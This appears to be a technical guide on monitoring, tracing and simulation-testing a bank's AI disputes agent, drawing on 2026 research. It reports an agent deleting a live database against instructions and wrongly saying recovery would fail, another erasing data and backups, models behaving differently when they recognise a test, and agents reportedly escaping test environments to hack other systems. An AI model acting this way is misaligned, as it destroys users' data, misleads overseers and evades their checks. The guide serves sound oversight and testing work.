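| Threshold | False alarms on one chart | False alarms across 20 charts | Average delay | Disputes affected by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One every 43 days | One every 2 days | 1.7 days | 45 |
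| 4 | One every 18 months | One every 27 days | 2.6 days | 70 |
| 6 | One every 18 years | One every 11 months | 3.6 days | 95 |

A threshold of 4 looks reasonable. Lowering it to 2 saves less than a day and gives the team a false alarm every other day, so people would soon learn to ignore the chart. None of the three thresholds meets the limit of 30 disputes, and real delays would be longer than those in the table because customers take days to complain. To meet the limit, the bank needs evidence that arrives sooner than complaints. A nightly reconciliation that covered the fault would show 27 mismatches on the first night, without a chart.

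The chart is most useful for smaller changes. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm on any day with five or more complaints, would find this fault in 2.7 days on average, with about twice as many false alarms as the chart with a threshold of 4. If the fault only doubled complaints to two a day, the chart would take about 14 days to find it and the simpler rule about 19.

### Drift

Drift is a change in an agent's inputs or behaviour compared with an earlier baseline. For example, disputes over undelivered goods may rise before Christmas, or a supplier's update may make the agent ask fewer questions. The bank can track drift by comparing each week's mix of disputes, refund sizes and tool calls per run with the baseline. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar security technique, in which software looks for tool calls in unusual sequences or with unusual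 arguments.

Drift isn't evidence of error. If a streaming company raises its prices and disputes over cancelled subscriptions double to 54 a day, that is real drift, but the agent may be handling every dispute correctly. But during the sudden fault, customers bring the same kinds of disputes as before and the agent makes the same calls, so these statistics hardly change even though every refund of that kind posts wrongly.

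The baseline can be misleading too. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted baselines and thresholds that would trigger a correction or a review. A baseline taken from the agent's first few weeks of live work, which is the natural choice, includes any failures already present. If the agent was leaving the warning out of 5% of runs in those weeks, a drift chart will never flag that failure.

### What monitoring finds first

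The most relevant experiment involves financial auditing. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Reins AI, monitored an agent that processes invoices, purchase orders, bank statements and similar documents. They generated documents for 120 fictional companies. For 100 of these, they ran the agent twice, once on clean documents and once on documents with a single planted error, such as a wrong total. For the other 20, they ran it only on clean documents, which gave 220 runs in all.

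The agent was at an early stage and had two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and the step that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. The agent reported no errors in any run. Eight automatic monitors then examined the processing logs and produced 10,453 findings. One monitor, reacting to the invoice defect, produced 10,057 of these, about 46 per run. The monitors produced the same pattern of findings whether or not the documents contained an error.

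Severity rules sent 243 of the findings, about 2%, to people and the rest to automatic tracking. But 220 of the 243 were the same alarm, raised once per run because the simulator had counted hidden system files as documents. Only the other 23 concerned the agent's varying behaviour.

Boston and colleagues conclude that monitoring a new system first exposes integration defects, meaning faults in how its parts connect, and that errors in individual tasks become detectable once engineers have repaired those defects. The experiment supports the first claim for one system, although the researchers already knew about both defects when they started. The second claim is a prediction, because they didn't repair the agent and run it again. Unsurprisingly, the planted errors made no difference, since the agent mishandled every document in the same way regardless of its contents. The study includes no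 data from real deployments.

A bank can still use the result. The sudden fault is an integration defect, and monitors may produce an alert for each dispute it affects. The team should group alerts by cause, so that 27 alerts about one changed tool become one problem with one owner. It should also be wary of flat error statistics in the first months, because a broken connection could be hiding the errors.

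### What a trace must hold

To investigate any of these alerts, the bank has to reconstruct what the agent did and what it knew, which it can't do from a log entry such as "refund posted" alone.

| What the trace should hold | What it settles in the lamp dispute |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, its instructions and the bank's policy | Which rules applied that day |
| Every tool call with its arguments | Which account number the agent entered for the £64 |
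| Every tool result in full | Whether the payment tool reported success |
| The data as the agent saw it | Whether both furniture payments were on the list |
| Approvals, with who gave them and for what | Whether the customer agreed to this claim for this amount |
| Times, and an identifier shared with other systems | Which ledger entry and which claim belong to the run |

People often overlook the data as the agent saw it, because it seems to be available elsewhere. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a share's recent performance. Without the price service's original response, nobody can reconstruct the run, since a new request may return different data. For the same reason, the bank should keep the policy text the agent read, or a fixed version of it, instead of a link to a page that someone may edit.

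Storage costs needn't be an obstacle. In a prototype that Rhodes and Kang built at their company, AlphaBitCore, a record of eight events compressed to about 1.1 kilobytes. At that size, 40,000 runs a month would take up 44 megabytes, though traces with full conversations and documents would be larger. With the stored responses, the bank can retrace a decision even after its supplier has retired the model, but it can't then test what the agent would have done if the customer had answered differently.

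Full traces also contain a lot of personal information. The bank should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them, and it may have to remove some fields before sharing them with a supplier.

### Missing and scattered records

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm states that a person approves every external email. An auditor can compare the logs of the agent, the server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway that delivers the emails.

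One email has a matching approval. For another, someone clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the approval server's complete log contains no approval, so the firm's statement is false. For a third, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. Yue Zhao and colleagues call this case undecidable, because a missing record of approval doesn't prove that nobody approved the email. The gateway also delivered four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three. The log's valid signature authenticates the entries it contains but doesn't show that the log is complete.

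One genuine exception disproves the firm's statement. To confirm it, the auditor needs evidence about every email, and that evidence must come from a source the agent's team doesn't control. The bank's payment system is such a source. The bank should match the trace and the ledger in both directions, because a refund in the trace with no ledger entry means a customer wasn't paid, and a ledger entry with no trace means money moved without any record of why.

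The supplier may hold other parts of the record. Rao and colleagues note that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information, and that logs from distributed systems are hard to combine. A bank that rents its agent may have the conversation and the ledger entry but not the instructions the model received. Unless its contract gives it access to those instructions, the bank may never find out why the agent skipped a warning.

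### Records that someone could alter

An agent's record usually comes from the same software that runs the agent. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting that software. Some records were wrong even though no one had tampered with them. When a model sent several tool calls at once, SWE-agent, a widely used coding framework, rejected them and saved neither the calls nor the rejection. It dropped replies from the record in this way, or for one similar reason, in 19 of 28 runs. Across five frameworks, 33 of 365 untouched records would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

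Most proposals for tamper-evident records use a hash chain. Each entry includes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain, so the bank should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a blockchain for this. NIST's cybersecurity centre has also called for logs that agents can't tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*.

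A hash chain protects an entry only after the software has written it. Dai and colleagues made one framework omit a reply or invent a sentence as it wrote its record, and the framework's own hash chain still verified in all 28 runs. Careful readers also miss many alterations. When given records with one subtle alteration, the best of three models noticed 49% of them and wrongly suspected 5% of the untouched records. Another model noticed 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the untouched records, and a panel of people noticed 37% of the altered ones.

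Mechanically comparing the agent's record with a second one worked much better. The researchers kept this second record outside the control of the agent's software. It covered the traffic between that software and the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. In the strictest test, with every rule fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. The tasks were short coding tasks, so the detection rate may not carry over to a bank.

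In another test, the framework changed a failed result into a success before the model saw it, so the log of the model's traffic also contained the false result. Only the log of what the programs had done showed the change. Similarly, if the changed tool behind the sudden fault reported success, the bank could find the error in its ledger but not in a second copy of the conversation.

### Two deleted databases

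In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to change nothing. It then told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

A review of the days before the deletion might have prevented it. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had complained of unauthorised changes, overwritten code and invented data by the eighth day of the trial, and discovered the deletion on the ninth. Anyone who saw those complaints as a reason to restrict the agent's access, and not just as evidence of poor work, could have cut it off from the live database on the evening of the eighth day. Replit began separating test and live databases automatically only after the incident. The agent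 also gave wrong advice about recovery, which is a reason to check the backups directly to see what can be restored.

In the second deletion, on 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, erased the company's live database in nine seconds. Jacobs explains in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the recent backups were on the same storage volume at the hosting provider, Railway, and were deleted too. The founder spent hours with customers rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, which were separate records that the agent couldn't reach.

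Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway's explanation that customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while a deletion by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour period to both.

An earlier complaint had shown the same gap. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that deletion by this route was permanent and had no grace period. The complaint was evidence of a design fault, whether a person or an agent had sent the command. A weekly search of complaints for irreversible losses could have given Railway several days to fix the fault.

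Another customer, who had accidentally deleted data inside a database, asked for the same recovery. An employee replied in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that this was a very different situation, because the safeguard that saved PocketOS was meant for deleted volumes. The bank should find out in advance how long each of the disputes agent's four kinds of change stays reversible, and review changes of each kind within that time.

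## Testing in simulation before launch

All the checks described so far start after the agent has handled a real customer's dispute. In a simulation, the bank runs the agent against invented customers and a copy of its own systems, so no one loses money if the agent misdirects a refund. Simulation is also fast. The bank's quality team would need more than three years to review 30,000 live runs. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations at the Brazilian bank Nubank that generated conversations in batches of 100, with each batch taking under ten minutes on average. At that speed, 30,000 conversations would take about two days. It is much harder to establish what a bank could learn about real customers from those conversations.

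### What a simulation consists of

A simulation needs a copy of the business systems, a simulated user, a set of scenarios and some graders.

The simulated copy holds the records the agent can read and change. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses one for an invented bank, with a database of accounts and transactions and 698 documents describing the bank's products and procedures. The agent starts with 14 tools and has to find others by reading the documents. The 97 tasks need an average of 9.5 tool calls and as many as 33. The best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when agents received the relevant documents at the start, the best completed only 39.7%. These agents used models that are now about a year old.

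Nubank's simulation is a shallower copy, in which any tool that would change a record is a mock. The simulator generates a plausible reply instead of running the tool. This tests whether the agent calls the right tool with the right details, but Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves the back-end systems, their delays and their side effects untested. A mock would hide the disputes agent's sudden fault, because it would report success whether or not the real refund tool worked. To find such faults, the bank has to run the real tool's code on copied records.

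A simulated user is a language model that plays the customer. Its instructions contain private facts, a manner of speaking, and rules for what to do at particular points. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, the customer wants to close a credit card because of its annual fee, but will keep it if the agent offers to waive the fee. The model must not ask for the waiver, because the customer it plays doesn't know it exists. In CXBench, the simulated customer sees the agent's messages and the draft dispute but not the tool calls. Without such restrictions, the simulated customer could do part of the agent's work.

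Test scenarios can come from rules, past cases and deliberate faults. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes at least two scenarios for each rule, one in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a breach. It also proposes cases just above and below any numerical threshold. Past cases supply complications that the rules may not anticipate. Deliberate faults include tool timeouts and outdated records. Scenarios can also include hostile customers. In *FraudBench* (2026), simulated callers try to persuade a banking agent to do something unsafe, and the right result may be a refusal or a handover to a person.

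Graders apply the same outcome and process checks as in live review, with the advantage that the scenario's writer already knows the right answer. The bank shouldn't grade by customer satisfaction. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 conversations between agents and simulated customers. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, nearly the same as the failure rate for the whole sample (57.3%).

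Scenarios contain mistakes too. According to *J-tau* (2026), even after revisions, tau-bench includes tasks that no agent can solve and tasks with more than one right answer. For their invented bank, Shi and colleagues had two people who hadn't written the tasks check each one and work through at least one valid solution by hand. They then checked the agents' runs for unintended shortcuts.

### A simulated dispute

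The bank could turn the lamp dispute into a scenario like this:

| Part of the scenario | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting records | Two payments to the same furniture shop, £64 and £46; the customer's account; the current policy |
| Opening message | The customer wants to dispute a payment to the furniture shop, but doesn't give the amount |
| Private facts | The £64 paid for a lamp that never came; the £46 paid for cushions that did |
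| Manner | Short replies that answer only what the agent asks |
| Rules for the customer | Reject any draft for £46; never ask whether the refund is final |
| Planted fault | The refund tool posts the money but reports a timeout |
| Expected end state | One £64 refund, one dispute record, one claim for goods not received, one letter |
| Process checks | The agent reads the policy before drafting, and gives the warning before the customer agrees |

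The simulated customer sends the opening message. The agent first queries the copied database, which returns both payments. When the agent asks which one she means, she replies "the lamp", which doesn't identify the payment, so the agent asks for the amount. It then asks whether the lamp arrived, looks up the policy and shows her a draft claim for £64. The draft matches her private facts, so she agrees to it. The agent hasn't warned her that the refund is temporary, and she doesn't ask.

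Next, the agent calls the refund tool, which adds £64 to the copied account but reports a timeout. Calling the tool again without checking would bring the total refund to £128. The agent checks the balance, sees that the money has arrived, files the claim and sends the letter to a dummy outbox.

The outcome grader passes the run because the final database matches the expected one. The process grader fails it because the warning is missing, so the run is a false pass. The tester can then change one detail, such as making the customer misremember the amount, and rerun the scenario, a controlled comparison that live traffic doesn't allow. If the agent omits the warning as often in simulation as it does live, there is a better than 99% chance that the common omission will appear at least once in 100 runs.

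### When people replace the simulated customers

Two studies have tested how closely simulated customers resemble people by having people play the customers on tau-bench. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people recruited online played the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

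The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people, averaging six components. Four cover how customers write, share information, ask for clarification and react to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings with those from the human conversations. For a behaviour that occurs at rate M in the simulation and H among people, the score is 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H). For example, people wrote politely in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o did so in 49.0%, which gives a score of about 48.

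The best model scored 76.0 for overall likeness to people, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Simulated customers were wordier and more cooperative than real ones. People kept 29% of their messages to three words or fewer, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one task, a person trying to return an air purifier typed just a name and postcode, wasn't sure which order it was, and took eight turns. GPT-4o explained everything in full sentences and finished in three.

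Such customers make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one of them. A tester using that model would see a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, an underestimate of about two fifths.

Making simulated customers more difficult can make them less realistic. Zhou and colleagues told one model to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but its overall score for likeness to real users fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A lower success rate for the agent doesn't prove that a simulation is realistic either. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work in which assistants performed worse with simulators trained on real users' conversations, and interprets this as exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators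 hide. In the tau-bench study, four models trained to imitate users also lowered the agent's success rate, but the researchers attributed this to the models not following their role instructions.

The human results are limited too, because the participants were acting out a script with none of their own money at stake. The researchers also used a judge model to discard conversations in which people played the role badly, which may have removed some of the most awkward customers.

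### Who the simulated customer resembles

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first ran the same agent on tau-bench's 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customers in 18 of these tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of runs. That isn't comparable with the 67% to 76% above, because the researchers chose three tasks from each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent never completed in five simulated runs to tasks it always completed. Its average success rate in those simulated runs of the 18 tasks was therefore 50%.

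The averages are therefore close, but the gaps at individual difficulty levels are larger. On the hardest tasks, the agent's success rate was zero with simulated customers and 30.8% with Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it was 39.0% with Americans. Across all levels, the average gap was 15.1 percentage points. Some of that gap probably comes from how the researchers measured difficulty. An agent that can complete a task one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the hardest tasks would have looked easier in a second set of simulated runs too.

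The agent also served some Americans worse than others. It succeeded in 50.6% of runs with white speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The simulation also matched AAVE speakers less well, with an average gap of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for SAE speakers. Among adults under 35, the gap was 18.9 points for Indian participants and 13.0 for SAE speakers. A bank that tested only with simulated customers could miss this uneven treatment.

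Conversations with people also fail for different reasons than those with simulated customers. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each type. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people, who more often misread their instructions or left something out. Many customers will name the wrong payment when they use the disputes agent, so its test scenarios should include this mistake.

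Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulation for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. With 200 runs with people and 200 with simulated customers, the bank would usually detect a 14-point gap in success rate, like the largest one on tau-bench. The bank should recruit people who write the way its customers do, including those who write imperfect English.

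### Testing the simulated customer

A bank might instead rely on a published measure of how realistic its simulator is. Hengguang Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested such measures in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by deliberately making ten defective versions of simulated users, including users who pursued the wrong goal, stopped too early or accepted broken work. Three existing sets of measures detected only five or six of the ten defects. None detected users who had been told to favour one particular agent, a bias that could decide a comparison between two agents. Users who accepted broken work even received higher combined scores than the normal ones.

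The researchers' own measures detected all ten defects, but the same team had chosen the defects. The conversations were also about building software and documents, not customer service. The bank can still use the method. For example, it could instruct a simulated customer to approve a draft for the wrong payment and see whether its own checks detect the error.

### A proposal to certify agents

Tuan and Sanyal propose a full system for approving agents before launch. It starts from an ontology, a formal description of the business that lists its roles, rules, measures and permissions. The system would use the ontology to derive what the agent may do and generate scenarios, then run them and issue a signed certificate for one version of the agent. Software would block any agent without a certificate. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform for this system.

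The researchers tested only how well the ontology helps a language model write scenarios. They compared it with a plain request, a set of invented customer types, and unstructured extracts from the same ontology. Each method produced 15 sets of 30 scenarios for financial services, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam.

| Part of the proposal | Status | Finding |
|---|---|---|
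| Scenarios that cover the rules | Tested | Covered 48.3% of 125 legal requirements, against 33.1% with customer types; not significantly better than a plain request (41%) or extracts (45%) |
| Scenarios that expose faults | Tested | Caught 40% of 25 faults planted in agents, the lowest of the four methods |
| Formal description of what the agent may do | Defined, with an example | None |
| Software that runs the scenarios | Proposed | None |
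| Certificate and automatic block | Proposed | None |

The advantage over customer types also appeared when two other models wrote the scenarios. However, the model that wrote the scenarios in the main experiment also judged all the results.

Tuan and Sanyal suggest rating an agent "Approved" if it passes at least 95% of scenarios, which would be too lenient for the bank. If the scenarios matched the bank's traffic and the disputes agent made no other mistakes, it could omit the warning in 5% of runs and still be approved, although the bank's limit is 0.5%. The bank should instead apply its own limit to each type of failure. The researchers describe their pass marks as illustrative, and none of the agents in their experiment reached 95%.

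### Covering the situations that matter

Counting the legal requirements that appear in at least one scenario is a start, but it gives little information about which combinations of conditions have been tested. The bank's 20 kinds of dispute, three account types, four customer manners and five tool conditions make 1,200 combinations. Running each one ten times would take about 20 hours at Nubank's speed. The bank can then add runs for cases where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as large refunds.

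The bank also needs to know what its list of scenarios leaves out. Its reviewers already read 800 random live disputes a month, so they can note whether each one resembles a scenario on the list. If 16 don't, the simulation misses about 2% of traffic. Even if all 800 do, by the rule of three, up to 150 disputes a month could still have no matching scenario. Before launch, the bank can run the same check on disputes that clerks handled.

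A scenario can cover a rule without catching an agent that breaks it. In Tuan and Sanyal's experiment, a judge model predicted that the ontology-based scenarios would reveal 55% of the planted faults, but they revealed 40%. The bank can check its own scenarios by deliberately breaking the agent, for example by deleting the instruction to warn customers about temporary refunds. If the agent still passes, the scenarios or the graders need fixing.

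### Comparing simulated and live results

The strongest evidence for a simulation is that its results match those from live use on the same kinds of case. Alcobaça and colleagues compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of Nubank's card delivery agent. A judge model scored both sets on five criteria. The largest difference was for the worst version, whose failure score was 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 with real customers. Simulation made the agent look worse here, but on tau-bench it usually made agents look better. So the bank can't correct its simulation results by assuming that simulation is always too easy.

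The bank could check whether simulation gives a realistic rate for the common omission by comparing its 800 live reviews with 2,000 simulated runs on the same mix of disputes. If both rates are near 5%, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.8 percentage points. The bank should make this comparison for each important kind of dispute, because a simulated rate that is too high for one kind and too low for another can look right overall. It can't make a useful comparison for misdirected refunds, because it finds only about one a year in its random live reviews.

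A new agent has no live results, so the bank could compare an earlier version instead, or let the new agent process copies of incoming disputes while clerks handle the originals. The copies are real cases, but they can't show how customers would have replied to the agent's questions.

### Putting versions in the right order

When the bank chooses between two versions, it mainly needs the simulation to identify the better one. Nubank's simulation correctly identified the best and worst of the four versions but swapped the middle two, and the correlation between simulated and live scores was 0.74. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a random order would rank the four versions at least as well one time in six. A simpler simulator, with less scenario planning, ranked the best live version last.

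Simulation still helped Nubank choose what to try with real customers. In simulation, a possible replacement model failed the check on retrieving status information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. Engineers reduced these failures before the live test, in which the share of customers who didn't ask for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points. That measure doesn't show whether the agent answered them correctly. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells the simulator.

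Simulated tests are much less reliable for choosing between agents with similar success rates. Bodhwani and colleagues ranked 25 agents using simulated customers and a judge model, then compared the ranking with how often the agents completed their tasks. The correlation was 0.94, but when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the judge model rated the worse agent higher 31% of the time. For pairs further apart, this happened less than 1% of the time. The success rates came from the same benchmarks, so the ranking could match performance in live use less closely.

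A simulation can also rank two options correctly but misjudge the size of the difference between them. *UserArena* (2026) tested simulated shoppers on two ways of choosing which products to show, and compared the results with those of a live experiment. The most accurate simulator's estimate of the difference in click rates was 28.7% too low. A small model without special training showed almost no difference. If a change makes the disputes agent slower but reduces omissions, the bank needs to know the size of the reduction to decide whether the change is worthwhile.

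### What 30,000 clean runs show

If the disputes agent completes 30,000 independent simulated runs without misdirecting a refund, the rule of three puts its simulated error rate below about 1 in 10,000. The live rate also depends on cases that the simulation leaves out:

live rate = covered share × error rate in covered cases + missing share × error rate in missing cases

Suppose the simulated scenarios cover 98% of disputes but leave out the 2% that involve joint accounts. In joint-account disputes, the agent sends 1 refund in 200 to the other holder's personal account. The bank handles 800 of these disputes a month, so the agent misdirects four refunds a month. These account for all of the rare severe errors, yet the agent could complete 30 million simulated runs without making one, because no scenario includes a joint account.

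If the bank knows nothing about how the agent handles the missing 2%, it can conclude only that the live rate is below about 2%. To show from simulation alone that the agent meets the limit of 1 in 500,000, the bank would have to prove that missing cases make up less than 1 in 500,000 disputes.

Results for the cases the simulation covers are uncertain too, because a real customer may give a confusing answer that a simulated one never would. Extra runs reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. Once that is small, the bank will learn more from new kinds of scenario and from runs with people.

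### Models that recognise a test

Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. If a model then follows rules more closely than it would with a real customer, simulation will underestimate its failure rate. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training may have taught the model to respond differently to requests that look like test questions.

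Simulated conversations often look different from real ones. At Nubank, 89% of real customers wrote 50 words or fewer in the whole conversation, compared with 22% of simulated customers. Seven experts who saw only the text correctly identified 42 of 50 real conversations and 35 of 50 simulated ones. A model could probably use some of the same clues to recognize a simulation, as well as others in the records, such as accounts with no history.

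The bank can make tests harder for the agent to recognise by using customers' actual wording, with personal details changed, and realistic account histories. It can also run the same scenarios with more and less obvious signs of a test. If the agent gives the warning more often when the signs are obvious, the bank has reason to distrust the rate it measured in simulation. The bank can also check the agent's reasoning for mentions of a test, but finding none is only weak evidence that the agent didn't recognise it.

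After launch, staff can open a few disputes through the ordinary app, using real accounts and a shop account that the bank controls. These runs pass through the live systems, so they show the agent far fewer signs that they are tests. The bank should also keep its scenarios private so that models aren't trained on them. Seshadri and colleagues chose an older model partly because newer ones may have seen tau-bench's tasks during training.

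### Keeping tests away from live systems

A test can also do real damage if the agent can reach live systems. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

A bank's test could also go wrong through a more ordinary mistake, such as copying the refund tool into the test environment and leaving the password for the live payment system in its settings. The agent would then move real money by following the scenario exactly. If someone forgets to disconnect the letter service, a real customer could receive a letter about an invented dispute.

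The bank should therefore give the test environment passwords that don't work anywhere else and block all outside connections it hasn't approved. Instructions to the agent aren't a substitute for these controls. Before running any scenarios, a tester should try to reach the live ledger and the letter service from inside the environment and confirm that both attempts fail. After the scenarios have run, the bank can search its live records for the invented account numbers.

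Sealing the environment makes it less realistic, since a copy can't reproduce everything the live systems do. Some live connections may be worth keeping, and Nubank's approach allows them for tools that only read information, such as a search of help articles. These tools still need limits, because an agent can send confidential data out in a search request.

### How other industries judge a simulation

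Regulators of medical devices and vehicles already accept some evidence from simulation. Under 2023 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, a manufacturer that uses a computer model in an application for a medical device first states which question the model will help to answer and how it will be used. The manufacturer then considers how heavily the decision will rely on the model compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The greater this combined risk, the stronger the evidence has to be that the software works correctly, that its results match experiments, and that those experiments resemble the intended use.

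The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles take a similar approach. A manufacturer that relies on simulation has to show what its tools can do and how accurately they reproduce physical tests. It also has to show that the data and software are sound and that its staff are competent to use the tools. Simulation is part of the evidence, alongside tests on tracks and public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes, and reports from vehicles in use.

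Much of this would work for the disputes agent:

| Requirement | At the bank | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| State the question | "Does the agent omit the warning in less than 0.5% of runs?" | Yes |
| Weigh reliance and harm | Rely less on simulation for misdirected refunds than for omissions | Yes |
| Check the software | Test the copied ledger, the tools and the graders | Yes, but a language model playing a customer has no equations to check |
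| Compare with reality | Compare live and simulated results for each kind of dispute | Only for failures common enough to measure live |
| Justify use in new conditions | Explain why results from one version or group of customers apply to another | Only weakly |

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. The FDA's guidance covers models built on physical or biological mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine learning. An engineer who has tested a simulated heart valve at several pressures can use physics to argue that the results also hold at pressures in between. The bank has no comparable theory of how customers write or how a language model responds to them. If its simulation matched live results for disputes over undelivered goods, that is only weak evidence that it will match them for disputes over cancelled subscriptions. The bank should compare simulated and live results separately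 for each type of dispute, and repeat the comparison whenever it changes the agent or the model that plays the customer.

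## Retesting before launch and after every change

When simulation reveals a fault, engineers change the agent's instructions, tools or model, and the bank must check whether the change worked and whether it broke anything else. The bank first runs a fixed set of scenarios on the current version and records the results. After fixing a fault, engineers rerun the scenarios that exposed it. They then rerun the whole set, because an instruction to warn customers about temporary refunds, for example, might also lead the agent to skip a question about delivery. A version that passes goes to a few customers first and to the rest later. The bank repeats this process after every change, including any the supplier makes without announcing it.

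A regression is a loss of performance caused by a change. Because agents vary from run to run, it is hard to tell whether a drop in performance is a regression or chance. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) found no comprehensive framework for managing this variation.

### Why one passing run proves little

The disputes agent left out the warning in 5% of runs before engineers tried to fix the problem. If the fix had no effect, the agent would still include the warning in eight independent runs in a row 66% of the time (0.95^8), so eight clean runs are weak evidence that the fix worked. If the failure rate were still 5%, a tester would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the omission at least once.

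Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k repeated runs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a counterpart to pass@k, a code-generation measure that counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts works. Pass^k is more relevant when failed attempts can't be discarded, as when a bank's agent issues a wrong refund. If a tester runs a task n times and c runs succeed, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With nine successes in ten runs, pass^4 is 126/210, or 60%. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks.

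In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. The same is true of the newer banking tasks by Shi and colleagues. The best agent completed 25.5% of them in a single run and no agent exceeded 13.4% on pass^4, whereas equal chances on every task would have given the best agent 0.4%. *Learning on the Job* (July 2026) still put the best published single-run results on these tasks at around 25%, though the models behind that figure are about a year old.

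Suppose two disputes agents both succeed in 95% of runs. One has a 95% chance of completing each scenario, so its pass^8 is 66%. The other always completes 95% of the scenarios and always fails the rest, so its pass^8 is 95%. Both give the same number of customers a bad result, but the second is easier to manage because the bank can find the scenarios it fails and give those disputes to clerks.

Pass^k is only as reliable as the check used to score each run. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass their check even if it returned an order without asking the customer to confirm, so the bank should also calculate pass^k for the process check.

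### How reliable recent agents are

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent study of repeated runs. It divides reliability into four dimensions and twelve measures, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions, and similar cost and time |
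| Robustness | Whether success survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

The researchers tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks, running each task five times. One was GAIA, which has 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files or run code. The other was the airline part of tau-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

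Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Averaged over both benchmarks, agents scored between 0.55 and 0.87, according to Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' results page. Two runs of the same task had different outcomes about 8% of the time for the agent at 0.87 and about 28% of the time for the agent at 0.55. Agents can also score high by failing consistently. The least accurate agent succeeded in only 16.7% of runs but scored 0.80, mostly by failing all five runs of a task.

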